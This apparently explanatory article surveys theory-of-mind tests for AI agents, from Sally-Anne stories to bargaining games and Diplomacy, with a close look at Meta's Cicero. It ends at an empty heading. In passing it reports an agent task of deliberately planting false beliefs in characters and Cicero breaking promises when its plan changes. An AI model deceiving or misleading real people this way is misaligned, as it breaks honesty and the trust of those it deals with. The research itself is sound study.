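# Negotiation and Diplomacy games as tests of whether AI agents model other players' beliefs

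## Why negotiation games are used to test what an AI knows about other minds

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behavior from them. Psychologists have looked for it in apes and young children since the late 1970s, and more recently researchers have looked for it in language models. These are neural networks trained to predict text, which now also write messages and choose actions for people. In most of these studies, researchers ask the model questions about a short written story. In others, the model negotiates with partners whose aims and plans it cannot see, either over a sale or in the board game Diplomacy, and researchers check how well it anticipates them.

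Negotiation is a slow and expensive way to run a test, so it helps to see first what the stories leave unsettled.

### False-belief stories

The standard example of reasoning about another person's beliefs is the Sally-Anne task, which dates from the 1980s. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a version in which Sally puts her sandwich on the table and leaves the room, and Anne then moves it under the couch. The test-taker must say where the sandwich is now and where Sally will look for it when she comes back. Someone who answers "under the couch" and "on the table" has represented Sally's belief separately from the sandwich's actual location. That representation is a belief model, meaning a representation of what another person takes to be true, which can be false and can differ from what the modeler knows. Sally's belief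 has to be false for the test to work, because if she had watched Anne move the sandwich, a child could answer correctly by pointing at the couch without thinking about Sally.

Language models do well on such stories. Hu and colleagues cite a study by Michal Kosinski in which GPT-4 solved 75% of the false-belief tasks, about the level of six-year-old children. Newer models do better still. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports that GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 made no errors on Sally-Anne stories, even when asked about second-order beliefs (what one character believes another believes).

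A perfect score may not show that a model "has" theory of mind, because people use the phrase to mean either that the model gives the answers people give or that it computes them the way people do. Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement in the field to this ambiguity. They draw a comparison with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead counts as recognizing itself if it reaches for its own head rather than the reflection. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it senses a red dot would pass this test without teaching us anything about self-recognition.

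A language model could learn a shortcut of that kind from its training text, where false-belief stories are common. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) tested for the shortcut by editing the stories. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and Sam, who cannot see inside, reads the label and believes that the bag holds chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still completed the sentence about Sam's belief with "chocolate", at 95% probability. In Ullman's view, one such failure outweighs many successes, just as a machine that gets 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right but fails completely on 213 × 261 has not learned to multiply.

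Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have fixed much of this. De Haan and colleagues wrote new versions of Ullman's edits, and Claude with its reasoning switched on solved every edited story about labels. But every model failed on a story in which Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin, while Adu is away, moves it to a suitcase, where anyone entering the room would see it. Claude's reasoning summary contained the phrase "a classic false belief task" and the conclusion that Adu would look on the chest. However, Adu only enters the room, whereas the returning character in Ullman's original looks around it. This flaw in the item makes the models' answer easier to defend than a score of zero suggests.

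Failures are about as hard to interpret as successes. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found that models often fail the transparent-container story because they miss the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. A model that lacks this knowledge about seeing might still reason well about beliefs.

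Phrasing also affects whether people and models attribute a false belief to a character. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found that both did so more readily when a passage ended with what the character "thinks" than when it ended with where the character "looks". The study compared answers from 41 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with those from 613 people. Only 14 of the models, or 34%, shifted their answers according to whether the character had seen an object move. These were small models, so the figure can't be used to predict how GPT-5 would perform.

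*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about what produces a correct answer. It examines attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, in two open models. Sahin and colleagues copied the output of one head at a time from one story into a paired story and measured how far the answer moved. One group of heads tracked whether a representation still matched the present state of the world. Much the same heads did this for a photograph of a scene that had since changed and for a copied Python list whose original had since changed. In the larger of the follow-up effects, a signal taken from photograph stories shifted the answers to belief stories at least as much as a signal taken from belief stories did. A model can apparently answer correctly about Sally using components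 that work equally well for an old photograph, though Sahin and colleagues allow that some computation specific to beliefs may also exist.

### What interaction adds

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, call story tests static because "nothing the model says changes what it is asked to infer" and no outcome depends on whether it infers correctly. In a negotiation, no narrator tells the agent who saw what, so it has to judge from offers and messages what its partner wants and plans. Each message it sends may change the answer, since a threat or a promise alters what the partner expects. If the agent misjudges, it gets a worse deal or loses territory.

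A language model can predict another player's moves accurately and still barely use those predictions when it plays. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. When asked to predict the next move, Llama-2 70B Chat was right 92% of the time, but its own play was only slightly better than random. With a win scoring 1 point and a loss scoring −1, it earned 0.86 points per round less than the best reply would have, while random play earns 1 point less on average. Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict a partner literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to one functional theory of mind.

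Those were old models, but stronger ones have shown the same gap. In *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark where agents must decide whom to inform, and when, in order to finish a joint task, seven frontier models averaged 45% on questions about beliefs in the hard tasks, and none completed any of those tasks in all three runs. Methods that raise scores on story benchmarks don't reliably help in conversation either. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried such prompting and training methods in live exchanges. They found no statistically significant gain when the model helped with math, code or documents, though the methods did improve GPT-4o's emotional-support conversations.

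*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) turns the Sally-Anne false-belief test into a task for an agent inside the scene. The agent receives a goal, such as giving a character a false belief about where an object is, and must reach it by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants. On false-belief tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of passing were about an eighth as high when it had to act as when it only answered questions, while GPT-5 showed no clear difference.

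Unlike the characters in that experiment, who go where the agent sends them, partners in Diplomacy and bargaining games have their own goals.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, first published in 1959. The map shows Europe in 1901, and each player commands the armies and fleets of one great power: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 34 supply centers, scoring territories that also determine how many units a player may keep. A player who controls 18 of them, a majority, wins. The game has no dice, and every unit has the same strength, so a unit cannot dislodge another without help.

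Players use support orders to help a unit move. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Meta's Diplomacy agent Cicero, gives the example "NTH S BEL - HOL", which tells the fleet in the North Sea to support the unit in Belgium in its move to Holland. Suppose the fleet is English, the unit in Belgium is French, and a German army stands in Holland. The French unit alone would meet an equal force and stay where it is, but with English support it attacks two against one and takes Holland. Players may support each other's units as well as their own, and much of the negotiation is about getting that support.

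Before each round of orders in Diplomacy, the players talk privately in pairs, and their promises aren't binding. All seven then write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. France must commit its unit before it learns whether England kept its word, and England may have promised Germany the opposite an hour earlier. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that a player has to consider whether partners will break their word and whether they doubt the player's own honesty. France's view of whether England trusts it is a second-order belief, and France may need to get it right before an attack on Holland is worth trying.

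In full-press Diplomacy, players can send each other messages, which no-press Diplomacy does not allow. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets off-the-shelf language models play the game, and recommends it as a test partly because a model cannot win by memorizing answers. That claim is probably too strong for the opening moves, which hobbyists have analyzed for decades. It is more convincing for the later game, where six other players keep changing the position and the conversation.

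### Bargaining over several issues

Bargaining experiments are smaller than Diplomacy games, and they give researchers an exact record of what the partner was hiding, which Diplomacy does not. For example, the buyer and seller of a used van might have to agree on a price and a delivery date. Each is given private weights, which divide 100 points between the two issues according to how much that party cares about each. Suppose the seller has 80 points on a high price and 20 on late delivery, while the buyer has 30 on a low price and 70 on early delivery. Each also has a reservation value, the lowest score that party would accept before walking away, which is 40 points for both in this example.

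| Deal | Seller's points | Buyer's points |
|---|---|---|
| Middle price, middle date | 50 | 50 |
| High price, early delivery | 80 | 70 |
| Low price, late delivery | 20 | 30 |
| High price, late delivery | 100 | 0 |
| Low price, early delivery | 0 | 100 |

Splitting both issues down the middle meets both sides' reservation values and looks fair, but a high price with early delivery gives each side more. That deal is Pareto-efficient, meaning neither side can do better without the other doing worse. A high price with late delivery is also Pareto-efficient, at 100 to 0, but the buyer would reject it. To find the better deal, the seller has to learn that the buyer cares more about the date than the price. A seller who assumes the buyer has the same priorities won't see that they can both gain by trading one issue for the other.

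Li and colleagues use the same plan with five issues and five levels for each. That makes 3,125 possible deals, few enough for a computer to list them all and mark the efficient ones. Two of the issues can be traded against each other, as in the van sale, and on one the two sides' interests are directly opposed. Another is compatible, meaning both sides want the same outcome and need only notice it, which human negotiators often fail to do. Because the researchers generate both point sheets, they know what each agent should have inferred and can question the agents about it once the transcript is fixed.

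In Diplomacy, the orders show what a player did, but there is no record of what the player believed. The bargaining record is also limited because it covers preferences, and a seller can learn how much the buyer cares about delivery without asking what the buyer believes.

### Whether good play requires a model of beliefs

How an agent learns to play affects how much it has to know about other players. A policy is a rule that gives the probability that a player takes each available action in a situation. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, making actions that lead to higher rewards more likely. In self-play, an agent practices against copies of itself.

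In a two-player game of pure conflict, such as chess, suitable self-play algorithms with enough computing power can in principle arrive at a policy that no opponent can beat on average, whatever that opponent believes. This guarantee does not hold in games that involve cooperation, because copies of one agent can settle on habits that no human shares. Bakhtin and colleagues report that a self-play method with superhuman results in two-player versions of Diplomacy did poorly in games with several humans, even when players could not exchange messages. A Diplomacy agent therefore needs some model of its human partners, though not necessarily a model of their beliefs.

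Riemer and colleagues point out that an agent can predict a partner perfectly without describing the partner's mental state, if it relies on something that always varies with what the partner is considering. It can also play the best reply without making an explicit prediction.

In the attack on Holland, one French player might expect England to help because England believes Germany is about to turn on it. Another might know only that English fleets usually give support after messages like these. Both order the attack. Their predictions differ once they learn something that affects England's beliefs, such as that Germany has just told England a convincing lie. The player who tracks England's beliefs now expects a different move, while the player who tracks its habits does not, unless past games contained enough such lies to learn from. This raises the question of whether success at Diplomacy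 or bargaining requires a model of beliefs or only good predictions of moves and offers.

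## Offers, preferences, intentions and beliefs: four things a negotiator can model

We can't tell from France's attack on Holland whether France tracks England's habits or England's beliefs. An agent can also model preferences and intentions, which lie between the two.

| What the agent models | Question it answers | Evidence that the agent models it |
|---|---|---|
| Moves and offers | What does this partner usually do next? | Its predictions beat chance in situations like those it has met before |
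| Preferences | How much does this partner value each outcome? | It predicts replies to kinds of offer that nobody has made yet |
| Intentions | What does this partner currently plan to do? | It names the partner's orders in advance, and keeps up when the plan changes but the preferences don't |
| Beliefs | What does this partner take to be true? | Its prediction changes when the partner's information changes and nothing else does |

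Each row accounts for something that the row above it cannot, but a player who models beliefs still needs to model what the other rows describe. For example, if France knows that England expects an attack, it can't infer anything about England's orders unless it also knows that England wants to keep its supply centers.

### From offers to preferences

A seller who has haggled over many vans may know how often buyers accept each price. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, call this kind of model subintentional because it describes behavior without ascribing beliefs, preferences or rationality to the other party. In one of their examples, the agent assumes that the other player chooses each action with a fixed but unknown frequency, and estimates these frequencies by counting past actions.

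Counting works as long as the offers stay similar. If the seller has only varied the price and now considers offering earlier delivery, the counts don't help. A seller who has worked out that the buyer puts 70 of 100 points on delivery can predict that the buyer will like the new offer, even though no buyer has replied to one like it.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to get from offers to preferences. Suppose the seller thinks the buyer equally likely to care most about price or about delivery. The buyer then proposes a low price and late delivery. In the seller's judgment, a buyer who cares most about price would make this offer with probability 0.6, and one who cares most about delivery would make it with probability 0.2. The rule multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the offer under that hypothesis, then divides by the total so that the results add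 up to 1:

P(price | offer) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

A second offer that provided equally strong new evidence would raise the probability from 0.75 to 0.9, but a buyer who merely repeats the first offer provides very little new evidence.

The answer depends heavily on the 0.6 and the 0.2, which are assumptions about how buyers with given preferences behave. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) makes such assumptions explicit and runs the calculation over many hypotheses at once. Each hypothesis consists of a weight for every issue and a ranking of the options within it. The method assumes that a party starts with an ambitious target and lowers it over time, so an offer supports a hypothesis if a party with those weights would value the offer at about the current target. A language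 model turns each message into a simple signal, such as "prefers this issue". The probability of that signal under a hypothesis is the issue's share of the total weight. The method then multiplies the probabilities of the offer and the message, as in the van example.

Konishi and colleagues tested this on a negotiation among six parties over a sports facility, where only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. Across 500 runs, all six parties agreed 62% of the time when every agent used the method, compared with 37% when the agents, all running on GPT-4.1, had only their prompts. A version that used only offers and ignored messages reached 56%, so most of the gain came from the arithmetic on offers. The method assumes that messages are broadly truthful, so a party could mislead it by overstating how much it cares about an issue.

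Knowing a partner's preferences doesn't guarantee a better deal either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that language models told their partner's priorities described them accurately but didn't reliably use them to get better deals.

### From preferences to intentions

In Diplomacy, preferences explain little about any one turn, because all seven players want much the same thing. Germany wants more supply centers, which is consistent with a move on either Belgium or Warsaw. An intention is what a player currently plans to do, so an agent that models Germany's intentions predicts which of the two moves Germany will order this turn. If Germany then makes a deal with England and turns east, the agent should change its prediction, even though Germany's preferences are the same. The intents that steer Cicero's messages are intentions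 in this sense, since they are planned moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to.

A model of intentions can register that a plan has changed without explaining why. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, built a simulation in which the reason is sometimes a false belief. Simulated pedestrians choose a type of place to visit, then pick one of that type that they believe is open. Every place is open, and neither the town nor the pedestrians' preferences change. A pedestrian may still stop visiting an old favorite because it wrongly believes the place has closed.

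### Beliefs: a worked case from Diplomacy

Suppose France has promised England peace but is going to attack. If England leaves the border undefended, it will lose three supply centers. England can prevent this by keeping a fleet at home, but that fleet would otherwise have captured a center elsewhere, so England gives up one center by defending, whether or not France attacks.

Let p be the probability England assigns to an attack. England loses 3p centers on average if it leaves the border open and gives up 1 center if it defends. It does better to defend when 3p is greater than 1, so when p is above 1/3.

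| Situation | England's credence in an attack | Expected loss with border open | Loss if England defends | England's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England has heard only France's promise | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | Leave the border open |
| Germany has warned England | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1 | Defend |

France attacks in both situations, and England has the same preferences and units. Only England's belief in the promise differs, and that difference changes England's choice. If France assumed that England knew everything France knows, France would expect a defended border both times and might call off an attack that would have succeeded. England's trust in the promise plays the same role as Sally's belief about her sandwich.

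A program that predicts moves from past games may have found that English players leave this border open nine times out of ten after France promises peace. It then correctly predicts an open border in the first situation, without representing anything England believes.

Suppose that in the second situation Germany tells France about the warning. The program will still predict an open border if it reads only the messages between France and England. It will probably make the same prediction if it reads Germany's messages but has seen few such warnings in past games. If it has seen many, and defense usually followed, it will also get the second situation right.

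A counterfactual probe can distinguish the two kinds of player more clearly. It changes one factor, holds all other evidence fixed and checks whether the agent's answer changes. Here, Germany could tell France that it sent the warning to Italy instead, and that Italy told no one. England's credence then stays at 0.1 and the border stays open. A player who tracks what England has heard changes its answer, while a program that has only learned to expect defense after a warning does not.

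England might also reason from a second-order belief. If it thinks France knows about the warning, it may expect France to call off the attack and so have less reason to defend. France could anticipate this and attack after all. An agent that models other players' beliefs has to stop this regress somewhere.

### Models of players who model each other

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi start from the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of how to choose when part of the situation is hidden. The agent gives a probability to each possible state of the world, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

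Their example is a game with two doors. Opening one wins a prize worth 10 points, and opening the other, which hides a tiger, loses 100. The agent can also listen for a growl, which loses 1 point, and it places the growl behind the correct door 85% of the time. If the agent is 90% sure where the tiger is on the last turn, opening the other door loses 1 point on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100), the same as listening, so it should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure. One growl isn't enough, but two from the same side make it about 97% sure.

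In the 2005 *interactive* version of this framework, the agent also assigns probabilities to different models of the other player. Some may be subintentional, while others are intentional, meaning that the other player is modelled as having beliefs and preferences and choosing rationally. The agent updates these models by working out what the other player has probably observed and how that would change their beliefs. It cannot alter those beliefs directly, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi say would amount to "mind control". In the Diplomacy case, Germany cannot set England's credence to 0.6 and can only send a message and predict how England will interpret it.

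When two agents play the tiger game, either can make the other's information useless by opening a door, because the tiger then moves to a random side and earlier growls no longer indicate where it is. Each agent therefore benefits from predicting whether the other is about to open a door, which depends on how sure the other is about the tiger's location. A creak suggests that the other agent has just opened a door.

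In one three-turn example, the first agent begins with no idea what the second believes. It listens once and hears a growl from the left and no creak. The second agent has probably heard a growl from the left too, but a single growl wouldn't make it sure enough to act. The first agent now assigns a probability of 0.97 to the second listening again, 0.025 to it opening the right door and 0.009 to it opening the left. A fixed model of the second agent's habits keeps these probabilities at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 whatever either agent hears.

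The better predictions raise the agent's score only in longer games. With one turn to play, an agent that models the other's beliefs scores the same as one that treats the other as random noise. With two turns, it scores more, but only because it accounts for the other agent behaving differently on its last turn. Tracking beliefs adds to the score from three turns onward. The tiger game is a toy problem, but it suggests that a bargaining test with only one or two offers could miss the benefit of belief modeling in an agent capable of it.

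Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the regress by building the models up in levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other players as part of it. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 players, a level-2 agent has beliefs about players up to level 1, and so on. Without a lowest level, no computer could in general work out the exact answer. Even with one, the amount of computation rises steeply as levels are added. If an agent considers ten possible models at each level, three levels require it to solve on the order of 1,000 single-player problems, each of which may be hard. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (2018) notes that most recent work on these models had tested them only on toy problems. Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in ordinary language, is far more complex.

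Players who reason one level deeper can also exploit an agent that reasons at any fixed level. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) describes how a level-1 agent can predict how a level-0 agent will revise its beliefs and use this to its advantage.

### What each order of theory of mind gains in bargaining

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015), in *Negotiating with other minds*, measured how much deeper models of a partner help a player in a bargaining game called Colored Trails. Two players start at the center of a board of 25 colored tiles. Each has four colored chips and a goal tile that the other player doesn't know. A player must use a chip of the same color to step onto a tile, so the players have reason to trade. They take turns making offers until one accepts or walks away. A player earns 100 points for each step toward the goal, 500 for reaching it and 50 for each unused chip, and each player loses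 1 point for every round of bargaining.

The simulated agents differ in their order of theory of mind:

- A zero-order agent only learns which offers its partner tends to accept. If the partner asks for three white chips, the agent lowers its estimate that the partner would settle for two.
- A first-order agent puts itself in the partner's position. When the partner offers a gray chip for a black one, the agent works out what that trade would be worth to the partner for every possible goal tile, and rules out the tiles for which the partner would gain nothing.
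- A second-order agent expects its partner to read its own offers in this way, so it also considers what each offer gives away. In one position, one of its possible offers would let the partner rule out five goal tiles, and another would rule out only two. The agent can choose the first to help the partner find a trade that suits both, or the second to keep its goal hidden.

Two zero-order agents can bargain surprisingly well, at best gaining more than 400 points between them in about four rounds. But each does better by adjusting more slowly to the other's offers, and if neither adjusts at all, they never reach a deal.

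A first-order agent can save a negotiation with a stubborn zero-order partner by finding an offer the partner will accept. The partner then gets the larger share, but the first-order agent still does better than it would with no deal. The negotiation can still fail. First-order agents assume that their partner adjusts as slowly as they do, and the slower ones withdrew without making an offer when they had to go first.

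Second-order agents usually earned more than first-order partners, whichever of them made the first offer, even when the second-order agents misjudged how quickly the partner learned. Against a zero-order partner, however, they did no better than first-order agents. A likely reason is that a zero-order partner forms no beliefs about anyone's goal that an offer could influence.

When two second-order agents met, they split the gains almost equally, and the strategy that was best for each also produced the pair's largest total. That total was smaller than the best total two zero-order agents achieved, partly because second-order agents spent rounds on offers they expected their partner to reject, to draw out a better counteroffer. De Weerd and colleagues had predicted that more theory of mind would raise the joint score, but found no evidence that it did so directly.

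Not all of these gains come from modeling beliefs. A first-order agent can infer its partner's goal, which is closer to a preference than a belief, and can look one offer further ahead than a zero-order agent. The step to second order is a better test of belief modeling, because a second-order agent also models what its partner believes about the agent's own goal.

De Weerd and colleagues also had 27 students play 24 games each against the three kinds of agent. The students outscored zero-order agents by 60 points on average and scored 50 points less than first-order agents. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of second-order agents. When the students faced a second-order agent, their offers looked more like those of such an agent, although nobody had told them that their opponents reasoned differently. Similar offers alone don't establish that the students were reasoning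 about beliefs.

### Whether a good predictor makes beliefs redundant

A skeptic can accept these results and still doubt that an agent needs to represent beliefs. A player's score depends on what the others do, whatever they think, and what they do depends on what they have seen and heard. An agent that learned to predict their moves from their observations well enough could therefore leave out their beliefs. The framework of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi supports this up to a point, since it defines every model of another player, including the intentional ones, as a function from that player's observations to the probabilities of its actions.

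*Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) simulates a version of Colored Trails in which two agents each make a single offer to a third player, who accepts the better one or neither. All the players can see each other's goals. After 1,000 practice games with the same board, chips and goals, a zero-order agent gained an average of 14.8 points against another zero-order agent, while a first-order agent in its place gained 16.8. A zero-order agent can even learn to act as if it were taking the third player's goal into account, without representing that anyone has a goal. So when the same situation repeats, an agent can do nearly as well without modelling goals.

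When the board, chips and goals changed in every game, the first-order agent gained 22.0 points and its zero-order rival gained nothing. With five colors and 25 tiles, there are about 300 quadrillion possible boards, so the zero-order agent learned nothing from one board that helped it on the next. It kept demanding all of the third player's chips and offering none. Second-order and third-order agents gained still more in this setting, but adding a fourth order did not improve the result further.

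That zero makes prediction look worse than it is, because the zero-order agent treated every board as unrelated to the others. In the 2015 simulations, zero-order agents also met a new board in each game, but they bargained well because they grouped offers by how many chips changed hands. Their task was easier in one respect, since they could learn from several rounds of offers within each game. The comparison still suggests that a predictor's success in new situations depends largely on how well it generalizes. A neural network trained on many boards would probably do far better than zero.

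The skeptic's position is harder to defend when players know different things. The rule for predicting England's moves takes England's observations as input, but France doesn't see what Germany writes to England. France first has to estimate what England has read, which is already a large part of modeling England's beliefs.

A belief model can handle a new pattern of who has told what to whom by combining a few things it already represents, such as what England has heard, how far it trusts the sender and what it stands to lose. A predictor might instead go straight from France's observations to England's move, averaging over everything England may have read. That works for situations that are common in past games, but the predictor needs examples of each new pattern, and seven players have 21 private channels in which new patterns can arise.

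Experiments with neural networks give mixed evidence on whether modeling beliefs improves prediction. In *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation* (2022), a network that learned to attribute beliefs to another agent correctly predicted which object the agent was heading for more often than a network that did not (44% versus 36% in one set of scenes). The first network may have done better because it had more information to learn from. Doering and colleagues controlled for this by training two networks on the same information about pedestrians' true beliefs and desires. One had to predict from its estimates of these and from the current path, while the other could use anything it had learned. The two were about equally accurate.

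The first network let Doering and colleagues ask what would happen if a belief changed. When they marked a place as closed in the network's estimate of a pedestrian's beliefs, the predicted chance of a visit fell, though in what they describe as a complex way. The other network did not use such an estimate to make its prediction, so they could not ask it the same question. For France, the equivalent question is what England would do if it stopped trusting the promise.

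Doering and colleagues point out that any finite record of behavior fits many combinations of beliefs and desires. They could check their network's estimates only because the simulation supplied each pedestrian's true beliefs. A language model playing Diplomacy has no separate belief estimate that researchers can edit. To test its belief modeling, they have to change what another player has heard and see whether the model's prediction changes.

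## What Cicero computes about the other players

Cicero is easier to examine than a language model that plays Diplomacy by itself, because Meta's researchers built it from separate parts and published the rules that connect them. A planner predicts every player's orders and picks Cicero's own. A language model writes messages to fit the plan, and filters discard the bad ones. Bakhtin and colleagues write in their abstract that the system works by "inferring players' beliefs and intentions from its conversations". Readers can check that claim against the published rules without playing a game.

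### From planned moves to messages

Cicero's language model has 2.7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2022. Meta's team trained it first on text from the internet and then on 40,408 games from webDiplomacy.net, in which people had exchanged almost 13 million messages. Before writing a message, the model receives the board, the recent orders, Cicero's conversations with all six other players and a skill rating from 1 to 5. Cicero always sets the rating to 5, so the model imitates roughly the best fifth of players.

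A message can imitate a strong player well and still not suit Cicero's plans, so the team gave the model another input, the intent, which lists planned moves for the sender and the recipient. If the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

To train the model this way, the team needed an intent for every message in the human games, but the records contained only the orders that players finally gave. Those orders are a poor guide to what a message meant if the sender was lying or if later messages changed the plan. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes a second network, the intent model, which the team trained to predict two players' orders from their conversation. They left out the 5% of turns that looked most like lies,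 which they identified by using a language model to estimate how likely someone was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn".

The intent model then labelled each message as though the conversation had ended there in agreement. The team added a line from each player confirming that the orders were in. On 194 messages the researchers had labelled by hand, the model's predictions contained the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 77% for the simplest version. Dropping the suspected lies accounted for the last four percentage points of that gain. This was the only step in which the team tried to detect lies, and it took place before Cicero played anyone.

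During a game, the planner supplies the intent, which consists of a move for Cicero and a move for the message's recipient. Cicero's move is the one it currently plans to make. The team chose this to keep the messages honest and to help Cicero coordinate, although it can give away an attack. For the recipient's move, Cicero considers moves that a human player might plausibly discuss at that point and that are at least a tenth as probable as the recipient's most likely move. It then picks the one that is best for itself, so a message can propose something the recipient wasn't going to do.

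Cicero recomputes the intent whenever it sends or receives a message. Mike Lewis, a team member quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, said that every message matches Cicero's plan at the time but that "sometimes it changes its mind". This is one way Cicero came to break promises.

Intents improved the messages. Two Diplomacy experts on the Cicero team rated messages in 126 situations without knowing which version of the model had written them. They judged 93% of the messages consistent with Cicero's planned moves, compared with 83% when the model was given the board but no intent. The share they considered notably good rose from 29% to 37% with intents.

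### The filters

A language model that usually writes well can still ruin an alliance with one absurd message, so Cicero generates several candidate messages and discards some. It has three main filters, in addition to simple checks for rudeness and repetition.

| Filter | What it discards | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | Messages flagged by any of 16 classifiers, which learned from deliberately corrupted messages | Caught 83% of the nonsense in a set of 362 messages |
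| Intent | Messages that make Cicero's planned move look less likely | Caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan, and discarded 24% of the others |
| Value | Messages that lower Cicero's expected score | Where experts had a preference, they preferred the message it kept 62% of the time |

The nonsense filter rejected about half of what the model wrote during the league games. The intent filter caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan, but this figure is uncertain because only 20 of the 1,013 messages in the test did so, and the filter caught 13 of them. Some contradictions got through. In one test game Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army to Venice and later told Italy that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice".

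The value filter is the part of Cicero that comes closest to modelling how a message affects its reader. For each of eight candidate messages, Cicero predicts how the recipient would move after reading it, then estimates how well its own planned move would do against that predicted move. If Cicero plans to attack an English territory and a candidate message tells England so, Cicero predicts that England is more likely to defend, and the message gets a low value. When the best and worst candidates differ enough in value, Cicero discards the bottom three and picks at random from the remaining five. The team set the threshold so that this would happen about 15% of the time.

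### Predicting moves with piKL

The planner's predictions start from an anchor policy, a network's estimate of how a person would move given the board and the conversation. The network learned this by imitating human games, and a policy trained only by imitation is easy to exploit. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the network gave a 94% chance that England would convoy an army to Norway. Then Russia wrote "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!", though England had agreed to nothing. The network now gave an 85% chance that the army would go to Belgium. In human games people send such thanks after a real agreement, so the network had learned that the message and the move go together, but not that the agreement causes both.

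An algorithm named piKL corrects for this by assuming that players also look after their own interests. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced it. Each player is assumed to seek the policy that maximizes

expected score − λ × distance from the anchor policy

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The number λ (lambda) is the weight given to that distance. The larger λ is, the more the player keeps to human habits rather than trying to maximize its score.

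This assumption leads to a simple rule for updating the prediction. Let Q be the score a move would earn on average, given what the other players will probably do. Then

weight of a move = anchor probability × exp(Q / λ)

and dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities. Suppose the anchor policy gives a player a 0.7 chance of keeping a promise and a 0.3 chance of attacking instead, and that keeping the promise is worth 1 point and attacking is worth 2.

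| λ | Weight of keeping the promise | Weight of attacking | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 × exp(0.1) = 0.77 | 0.3 × exp(0.2) = 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.7 × exp(1) = 1.90 | 0.3 × exp(2) = 2.22 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 × exp(2) = 5.17 | 0.3 × exp(4) = 16.38 | 0.76 |

The prediction hardly moves from the anchor at λ = 10, but at λ = 1 the extra point makes betrayal slightly more likely than not.

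The value of attacking depends on whether the victim defends, and the victim's policy is changing too, so piKL repeats the calculation for the players in turn and averages each new policy with all the earlier ones. Suppose λ is 1 and the victim becomes more likely to defend after the first update, which cuts the value of attacking from 2 to 1. The two moves are now worth the same, so the second update gives attacking its anchor probability of 0.3. The average probability of attacking over both rounds is 0.42. With enough rounds, the averages settle at an equilibrium, where no player could improve its combination of score and closeness to the anchor by changing only its own policy. Cicero runs 256 rounds for each of the other players.

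Cicero measures value as a share of the final score, which totals 1 across all players, so its values of λ are much smaller than those in the example. It draws a new λ each round from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, then scales it up where a position's outcome is very uncertain. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) suggest reading each value as a type of player. Some types stay close to customary play, others rely more on calculating the value of their moves, and no player knows another's type.

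There is decent evidence that this mixture of habit and self-interest describes how people play. Jacob and colleagues tested piKL on 226 human games of no-press Diplomacy. At λ = 0.1, it predicted the players' orders about as accurately as pure imitation did, and it scored 1.4 times as much as pure imitation when playing against imitators. Two agents trained by self-play predicted only 29% and 38% of orders correctly, so people evidently play differently from self-taught programs. These games had no messages, so players could not make promises.

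### A separate prediction for each partner

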